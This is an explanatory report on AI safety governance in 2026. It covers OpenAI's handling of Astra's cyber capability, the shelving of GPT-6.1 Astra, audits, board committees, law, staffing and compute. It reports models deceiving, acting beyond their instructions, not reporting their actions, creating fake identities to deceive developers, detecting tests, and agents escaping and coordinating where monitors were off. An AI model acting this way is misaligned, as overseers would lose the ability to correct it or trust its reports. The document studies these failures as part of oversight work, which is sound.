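In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the top level of its framework for the first time, after tests of Astra, an unreleased model, showed a large advance in hacking ability. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model has Critical cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

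The April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development in this situation until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that point.

The company was more selective, pausing only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

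Astra was one reason for the two-week pause. Fortune (2026) also linked the pause to the Hugging Face incident, an attack that did not involve Astra and that OpenAI did not notice until a week after it happened. It is therefore hard to know how much OpenAI would have slowed down because of the test results alone.

It is debatable whether this amounted to the halt that the framework calls for. OpenAI could argue that failing to rule out a capability is different from finding it, and that it immediately set stricter controls, after which work that met them could continue. A stricter reader could reply that, in its own governance framework, OpenAI describes treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. Eleven days after the announcement, OpenAI was also still putting the new security requirements in place. Under Appendix B, the leadership that wants to release the model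 decides which reading applies.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. So two developers with broadly similar reports and thresholds can reach opposite conclusions about pausing, although they were judging different models.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was indeed Critical and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence for both conclusions. Astra scored perfectly on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this second test than the earlier model,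 GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

Several safeguards had changed by then. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave each model extremely hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is less reassuring than it looks, because a model may behave better in a test built around a known incident than in a situation its developer has not thought of.

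OpenAI at first restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and it added monitors to the released product that can pause or stop a task. It warned that these would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026). This is an unusually clear case of a test result changing a product's safeguards, even if the Hugging Face incident was part of the reason.

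It is much less clear who made the decisions. In its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI uses "we" throughout. It doesn't mention the SAG or its recommendation, or name an executive who approved the slowdown or the release. Under the company's rules, the chief executive or a delegate had the final say. It is not known whether the SAG asked for a longer delay, a shorter one or the one that took place.

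### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, less than four weeks after releasing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal had broken the news. Jain explained that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

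Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it reported the actions it had taken. These failings make each other worse, because a user can correct an assistant that oversteps if it reports what it did, but has little chance of doing so if it doesn't.

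It is uncertain which "bar" the model missed. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for deception, but staff can cite evidence of minimal deception in a Safeguards Report to argue that a dangerous model will not cause harm by itself. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, its results would have weakened that argument, and the SAG would have had grounds to find the safeguards insufficient. But OpenAI may equally have decided, outside any formal procedure, not to replace a product with one that behaved worse.

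OpenAI had also updated some of its alignment evaluations and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions, according to a 22 September entry in the changelog to that model's system card (OpenAI, 2026). It is not known whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed the old versions or the new ones.

On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published worrying results for GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) relays the institute's finding that, in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, for example by creating fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called it the company's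 most aligned model to date. OpenAI's review can evidently stop a model that fails the company's own tests, but those tests may miss behaviour that outsiders find.

Jain explained the decision publicly but may not have made it. The head of safety systems may have recommended it to the chief executive, who agreed, or may have had delegated authority to decide. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) attributes the choice to OpenAI as a whole. Neither the company nor these reporters described a disagreement between the SAG and leadership over this model or Astra's delay, so neither case shows what happens when the SAG advises against a release that the chief executive badly wants.

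Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but objects to a private company making it. Having the best model on the market is worth a lot of money, and a competitor could take advantage of any delay. The cancellation is some evidence that companies won't always give in to this pressure, since OpenAI announced it the day before its developer conference, when some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson replies that one good decision doesn't guarantee the next, and that governments should be able to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

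OpenAI cancelled the release but kept the base model, and planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on it while working on the failings that had stopped this version. The model could still act without permission during tests or internal use, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, lists alignment tests and close monitoring for models in internal deployment, as well as protections for the public release.

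### Harms outside the chain

Both Astra decisions concerned models that might hack or deceive, which are dangers OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework to address. Many other harms never enter this decision process. OpenAI tracks a capability under the framework only if there is a plausible and measurable path from it to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

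Emotional reliance on a chatbot fits these criteria poorly. A lonely user might spend more time with ChatGPT each week and less with friends, without any identifiable moment of harm. Even among millions of people, this would look like many private troubles rather than a catastrophe. ChatGPT's excessive flattery after an update in April 2025 was a problem of this kind. Sexual content is not among the tracked categories either.

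OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, arguing that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. It planned to address them through the Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The 2026 governance framework restores part of the subject as "harmful manipulation", which covers influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to this category exploratory, has set no measurable levels for it, and prefers to monitor such misuse after release. A model's persuasiveness is therefore unlikely to delay a launch.

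Companies have safeguards against these harms, including behaviour rules, filters, age limits and ordinary safety tests. But OpenAI's two governance documents do not say who must review a change that could cause such harms, or who may refuse it. A new feature can go to the SAG if it significantly alters how people use a model, but the committee would then ask whether the feature affects risks from biological weapons, hacking or self-improving AI. The documents require neither a Capabilities Report nor a Safeguards Report for a change that makes ChatGPT sound more affectionate.

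## Oversight by boards, auditors and the law

Every team and committee that handles a release at OpenAI ultimately answers to the chief executive. Directors, auditors and regulators are outside that chain of command, so they can question the quality of the company's safety work without worrying about a promotion. But they see little of the company's daily work and depend on what it shows them.

### The three lines model

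Most listed companies, and banks in particular, organise risk oversight with the three lines model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies this model to AI. The first line makes and sells the product and is responsible for managing its risks. The second line gives the first specialist support, but also monitors and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, takes no part in operations and reports directly to the board on how well the company manages risk. In a bank, the lending department grants loans, the risk department challenges the large ones, and the internal auditors check whether those challenges affect lending decisions.

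An AI developer's teams would fit into the model roughly as follows.

| Role | Task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Makes the product and manages its risks | Researchers who train the model, product staff, safeguards engineers, trust and safety |
| Second line | Advises, monitors and challenges the people above | Capability evaluators, governance staff, committees such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
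| Third line | Tells the board whether risk management works | Internal auditors, if the company has any |
| Outside the company | Gives the board and the public another opinion | Independent evaluators, external auditors, regulators |

Some people belong in two rows. Alignment researchers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests are doing first-line work, because they are building a safeguard. If they also measure how often the model refuses them, they are checking their own work. OpenAI's head of safety systems oversees both the building and the checking.

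Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was there to make decisions or to challenge them. This matters because an officer who has approved a release is badly placed to tell the board that the approval was a mistake.

### Schuett's argument for internal audit

Schuett argues that AI developers should fill the empty third line. The argument has five steps:

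1. Methods for assessing the risks of advanced models are young, so some of a developer's methods will be flawed.
2. The people who use those methods have reasons not to notice the flaws.
3. The board is responsible for overseeing risk, but it learns about risk from executives.
4. Developers do not seem to have anyone whose job is to find out whether their risk management works.
5. Internal auditors who report to the board would find some of the flaws and tell the directors.

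The claim that testing methods are flawed has held up well. Schuett worried that developers would leave some capabilities untested, that laboratory results would not carry over to the real world, and that models might one day behave differently when tested. GPT-6 Astra has since often seemed to recognise when it was in a simulation.

A pause is extremely costly, which puts pressure on the staff who judge safeguards to find them adequate. They might follow the company's safety framework only superficially. Directors are unlikely to catch this, because most of them work part-time and executives may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett cites as a cautionary example the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld information from them. But Schuett admits it is hard to say what internal auditors would have changed.

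The auditors would attend meetings, interview staff and read documents. They would ask how the company chooses its tests, and could try to predict later test results from earlier ones to see how well the tests indicate a model's behaviour elsewhere. They could also hire outsiders to attack the company's security, and employees could bring concerns to them. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the risk officer's estimate of how large a danger is.

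The least certain part of the argument for internal audit is that it would improve an AI developer's safeguards. Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors. Accountants can also check a company's books against a recognised standard, and none exists for testing whether a language model might deceive its developer.

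OpenAI's Hugging Face incident suggests that auditors could find some safety problems more easily than others. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, the company acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved. An auditor with no training in AI could have discovered this by comparing a list of where agents were working with a list of where the monitors were switched on. But an auditor who saw the agents' improvised message board might have missed its significance, as OpenAI's own staff did.

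One of three limitations Schuett concedes is that internal audit annoys busy people and can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods and added weeks or months. Schuett adds that a delay can also be in the company's interest, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

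Senior managers can also capture the auditors by finding informal ways to influence them. Schuett recommends adding outside auditors, which helps only if they are harder to influence. Audits also require skilled auditors, and few people know both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing.

Schuett still thinks developers should have internal audit despite these problems. But the problems suggest that a weak audit team could be worse than none if it gave directors confidence in methods it did not understand.

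### How a developer could build an audit team

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) turns Schuett's proposal into practical choices, starting with what to audit.

Auditors can examine the model itself, for instance by checking whether classifiers block harmful answers. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but few experts can do it, and the findings go out of date as soon as attackers find new techniques. Auditors can instead examine the systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors already know how to do much of this, and the findings last longer.

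Governance checks examine whether the right people make decisions with the right information. They are the cheapest option and disrupt releases least, but they can mislead. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures in 2017, but failed to patch a known vulnerability that hackers then exploited. Auditors of OpenAI's release procedure could likewise find that the Safety Advisory Group had received every report on time, without noticing that the tests described in those reports were poor.

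Gomez and colleagues favour a head of internal audit who works for the company and brings in outside specialists. The head can see the most sensitive material, and the specialists add skill and credibility. If a developer staffed the team entirely from its own safety researchers, they would be auditing safeguards they had just helped to design, unless it imposed a waiting period. A fully outsourced team looks more independent, but it knows the company less well, needs to take confidential information off the premises, and has a conflict of interest if its firm also sells the company advice. A developer could still start with an outsourced team. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

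Timing is a harder problem, because companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas only about once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major AI releases at roughly 110 days, so three models could reach the public between audits. They suggest auditing the riskiest areas more often, especially after an incident, and doing quick reviews that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. Even these reviews may be too slow for a company that planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra the month after GPT-6 Astra. Internal auditors are therefore unlikely to replace the release review, but they could tell the board whether it works.

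The company also has to decide what auditors may see. Organisation charts and policies are safe to share but show only how things should work. Interviews and incident records show more of what people do. Logs, test results and code give the strongest evidence but would do the most harm if they leaked. A company could reduce the risk of a leak by letting auditors inspect this material only in a secure room or for a short time.

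### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was initially much closer to management. When the board formed it in May 2024, its members were the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on the safety of his own company. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June.

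After a 90-day review, the committee recommended changes that made it more independent. The Decoder reported that Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman was no longer on the committee. Senior managers would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases.

The committee's powers became part of a legal agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. OpenAI wanted assurances from the attorneys general of Delaware and California that they would not object, and made promises in return. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), it agreed to the following:

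- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit's board, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit that release.
- Directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
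- The SSC's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

An approval right could go further than the power to halt a release, because the company might need the committee's consent before every launch. The memorandum describes the approval right as existing practice, although OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, written six months earlier, doesn't mention it. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what counts as "safety and security". Publishing the contract would probably settle the matter.

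Kolter said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential dangers. Fortune gave the example of a chatbot so poorly designed that it damages people's mental health. On that reading, the SSC could stop a version of ChatGPT that makes users emotionally dependent, a harm that the Preparedness Framework does not track. However, someone would first have to tell the committee about the problem, and the framework does not require anyone to do so.

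During the court battle between Musk and Altman, Kolter testified that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay, and that many other times its requests for more data had delayed a release. Kolter reported no resistance from the company. This is good evidence that the committee is more than a formality, but the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long, or whether their safeguards changed.

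Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has enough help. The group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help these directors oversee the company. The campaigners have an interest in finding fault, and OpenAI may provide staff without announcing it. Still, a director who receives a long Safeguards Report a few days before a launch needs it checked by someone who does not work for the executive who wrote it.

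Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only one who did not. The Delaware agreement called for at least two such directors within a year, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, and California's has a similar term. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked for the US government's AI testing centre, appears to be the second. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the SSC, with a non-voting observer's seat on the company's board.

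In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano added that the appointment was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

It is not publicly known whether the SSC heard about the agents' earlier escapes before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation, but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The SSC's chair has a right to whatever the company's directors receive, but this does not help if staff inform neither board. OpenAI has since said that the SSC oversees its investigation of the incident.

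The attorneys general enforce these agreements. OpenAI must warn California before it makes any material change to the SSC's authority, and a court in San Francisco resolves disputes. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar duty to give notice of significant changes in governance. An attorney general would hear in advance if OpenAI planned to reduce the committee's authority, but OpenAI would not have to give notice if the committee kept all its powers and stopped using them. California's officials would have to find that out at their regular meetings with OpenAI, held quarterly with senior staff and twice a year with the nonprofit's directors.

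### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trustees can elect and remove some of the company's directors, but they have no power over releases. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic consulted the trustees on changes to the policy. Before going ahead with a release covered by its risk reports, it told them of the decision and passed on feedback from staff and outsiders.

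The trustees could object at that point, but they had no vote on the release. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagreed with them, the trust could only choose directors who would be tougher on management. That might change how Anthropic handles its next model, but it would do little about a flaw that staff found two days before a launch.

OpenAI's nonprofit has more formal power than Anthropic's trustees, because it can halt a release as well as appoint and remove the company's directors. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to remove themselves to replace it. Anthropic's trustees do not have this conflict, so they may be more able to replace a board that neglects safety, though they may be less able to stop a single bad release.

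### What the companies promise in writing

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI compared the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies with practice in older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 criteria, weighted by importance, from 0% if its framework did not mention the subject to 100% if it made an exemplary commitment. They gave higher scores to companies that said they "will" do something than to those that said they "may". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the scores.

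The median company scored 18% overall. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied its competitors' best commitment on each point would have scored 75%. That gap was the largest in the study, and it suggests that the companies could commit to much more using existing practices. Banks, for example, have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades.

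| Company | Internal audit | External audit | Board risk committee | Named owners for risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% | 25% or less |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 10% or less | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less | 25% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 10% or less | 25% or less |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 10% or less | 25% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 25% or less |

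OpenAI's scores are uneven because its framework gives directors a clear role but no internal auditors to check the reliability of the reports they receive. Microsoft shows almost the opposite pattern. It makes senior executives responsible for risks and mentions internal audit, but includes little about the board. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had written a report on a model's safeguards without checking whether the safeguards worked.

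The scores rate companies' written frameworks, so a company that broke every promise could still score well, and one with excellent auditors would score badly if its framework were terse. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, so G42's high score for external audit deserves some caution. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

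The wording can still matter to outsiders. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might review a model, and a later version replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". The councils may meet as before, but a journalist or regulator can no longer use the framework to ask which of them approved a release.

All 12 companies scored zero on one criterion: none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

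### What outside evaluators get to see

METR (2026) worked under such limits when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, to a version without the usual safeguards and to the model's raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR disclosed these conditions to its readers. Readers cannot check whether OpenAI changed the conclusions, though nothing suggests that it did.

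Evaluators often have to rely on what developers tell them. According to Gomez and colleagues, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers about its assumptions and did not inspect the sensitive evidence directly. Schuett notes that METR sees itself as a research organisation, not an auditor. Financial auditors have professional standards for judging when they have seen too little evidence to give an opinion, but AI evaluators mostly have to decide this for themselves.

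After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work in its building for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report noted it. That statement is more useful to a reader than a notice that the company approved the text. But the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than three people could read in six days, and the investigators concentrated on a single week in July.

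Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September to ask, among other things, whether the company had restricted the investigators' access to information, though the question is not evidence that it had.

Three days later, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* mentions this promise and a commitment to embed outside safety auditors in the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote it as a letter to the SSC and other advisers. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to retreat. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, so the three knew the arrangements well, although they were in dispute with OpenAI.

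Such access could be a large improvement. An evaluator who works in the building for months can ask an engineer why a monitor is switched off, and might find the problem before it causes an incident. But employees also sign confidentiality agreements and can lose their access overnight. The phrase does not specify who chooses the evaluators, whether they may publish without approval, or whether they can take a concern directly to the SSC. An evaluator who saw everything but could tell only management would be in much the same position as OpenAI's own safety staff.

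In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

### What the law requires

Legislators have so far mostly required developers to write down their own arrangements and keep to them, although they could make companies appoint auditors or safety officers.

The European Union's AI Act, enforced by the European Commission's AI Office, sets binding duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can sign a Code of Practice to show that it meets them. Under the code's commitment 8, the company must decide and document who is responsible for each part of managing severe risks. Someone must also assess whether the whole process is adequate and report to the board or a similar body. This role resembles the third line, but Gomez and colleagues stress that the company can choose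 who does the work and how.

In addition to oversight by its Irish subsidiary's board, OpenAI describes "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" to make sure that its staff follow the rules. It has not said whom the reviewers answer to. If they answer to management, the reviews would not count as internal audit in Schuett's sense. OpenAI's public Frontier Governance Framework only summarises a fuller document for the EU, which may name an auditor.

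California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers their internal governance practices. The law doesn't require a committee, a safety officer or an auditor. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for OpenAI, in which the nonprofit's stake alone is worth close to $200 billion. Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

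Because the law holds a company to its own promises, a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise less. Not For Private Gain objects that several of OpenAI's promises, such as the halt to development at the Critical level, appear in its Preparedness Framework but not in its Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI uses to comply with SB 53. On outside testing, the Frontier Governance Framework says only that OpenAI "may" seek expert input. It also refers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix on who makes decisions, but a court would have to decide whether that reference makes the appendix enforceable.

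Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Like California's law, it leaves developers considerable freedom in how they arrange their teams. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can sue them.

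Three proposals in the US Congress would go further by letting a federal regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None was law in early December. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave developers the most freedom, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so a chief executive could no longer make the final decision alone. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Their access would be similar to what Altman promised, but it would not depend on the company's goodwill. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

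## Staff, computing power and testing time

A committee with the power to halt a release can only act on problems that somebody has found. Finding them takes people with the right skills, enough computing power and enough time before the launch. If evaluators get three days, they may miss a flaw that they would have found in three weeks. The committee will then approve the model in good faith, and the flaw will reach the public even though nobody was overruled.

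A company can partly make up for a shortage of one resource with more of another. Evaluators with more computing power can run more tests at once, and a larger team needs fewer days. But neither shortens a laboratory trial, and new staff need weeks to get to know a model.

### Counting safety staff

The broadest public figure for OpenAI is Kolter's, about 200 people, which includes those who write rules as well as those who run experiments.

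In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported a much smaller count. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that August that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety there and that only about 16 remained. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that can do most economically valuable work, and AGI safety is research on keeping such systems under control. Kokotajlo made his estimate from outside the company and excluded staff who worked only on the safety of existing products. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record but did not give a number.

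Kolter's total includes many jobs that already existed in 2024 but that Kokotajlo did not count, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI's safety staff grew more than tenfold. The departures mattered for current systems as well as future ones. Goldman points out that AGI safety researchers developed some of the most effective ways to stop today's models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons.

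Any count of safety staff depends on who qualifies. Suppose an alignment researcher spends one day a week training a model to refuse dangerous requests and the other four training it to follow all kinds of instructions better. The work on following instructions makes the model safer in some ways, but it also makes it a better product. A company could count this person as one safety employee, as a fifth of one, or not at all. It would have to make similar choices about security engineers and any contractors who review flagged conversations.

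Staff counts for other developers are scarce, and would be hard to compare with OpenAI's. Anthropic's Safeguards team enforces rules on accounts as well as testing models, so it would look large beside a rival's team that did only research. The number of people who maintain a particular safeguard, such as a self-harm classifier, would be more useful, but developers rarely publish figures that specific.

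Total staff numbers also don't show shortages of particular skills. A company with 50 policy writers and one biologist still has to wait for the biologist when work requires expertise in biology. OpenAI has advertised for specialists ranging from mental health policy writers to emergency response analysts. After the Hugging Face incident, it needed people who could isolate risky programs from the internet, remove unnecessary access privileges and collect security logs.

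AI is also making headcount a less informative measure of how much a safety team can do. According to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day of human work. Safety staff who use such agents can do more than a team of the same size could a few years ago, but their colleagues in research also use them and produce more for safety staff to check.

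### Turnover among heads of safety

OpenAI's Preparedness team has had three heads since late 2023, and none stayed a full year. The table combines the changes already described with details from Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry.

| Period | Head of Preparedness | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning |
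| July 2024 to about March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, while Tejal Patwardhan ran daily operations | Candela became an intern on a healthcare team, and later moved to recruiting |
| About March 2025 to February 2026 | No single head | OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025 |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Scandinaro moved to work on self-improving AI |

In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. Within about 16 months, the company divided this work, hired someone to lead it again, and then removed that person. The specialists may have carried on much as before, but a new head needs time to learn which tests are reliable and which promises the company has made, and Scandinaro had about six months in the post.

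Safety Systems, the larger group that includes Preparedness, also changed heads in 2024 and 2026. Five senior staff belonged to the original Safety and Security Committee of May 2024. Within a year, only two of them, the chief scientist and the head of security, still had the same or similar jobs. One former employee told Obsolete that safety work was so divided that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

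These changes look less unusual beside the rest of OpenAI. Robinson, who wrote its launch safety reports, left after three and a half years and was by then "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). That could mean that people leave quickly, or that the company has hired very fast. An outsider would need OpenAI's private personnel records to find out whether safety staff leave sooner than others. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026.

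### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Computing power, or compute, comes from the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Safety researchers need it to train experimental models and to repeat tests often enough to catch rare failures. They compete for it with colleagues whose models earn the company money.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had about 25 members when OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, and had never received anything close to the promised computing power.

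Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn how this happened. Superalignment got a far smaller amount through the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips for new projects between budget rounds, but executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. The team still published a study in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but had to give up more ambitious ideas.

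Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not comment. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, publicly confirmed part of the story when he resigned, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. OpenAI has not released the allocation records that would show the exact amount.

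The sources disagreed about the cause. Five told Kahn that the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped working at the company. Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source thought the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, a public promise did little for the team without a powerful executive to insist on it.

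The promise was also vague. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the promise could have meant 20 units a year for four years, or 20 units in total. The total could have come as 5 units a year, or as 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team which of these OpenAI meant. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have provided only 1 or 2 units in the first year without falling behind, but it dissolved the team long before the large final instalment was due.

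The promised amount was also based on the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, so it would not have grown with the company. If OpenAI later had 1,000 units of computing power, the promised 20 units would have been 2% of the total.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose records that would make such promises easier to check. Each company would log the purpose, chip type and hours of all its computing work, and publish the share that goes to each purpose. In their example, a company at full speed uses 66% of its compute to make models more capable, and one that is holding back uses 20%. They want outsiders to be able to verify a slowdown, but the same log would also have shown how much compute Superalignment received and whether its chips were old or new, which matters because an hour on an old chip supports less research. A company could still mislabel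 ordinary research as safety work.

### What monitoring costs

In August 2026 OpenAI said that the monitoring it had expanded after the Hugging Face incident uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to produce output. While a model writes, small detectors inspect its internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and written reasoning.

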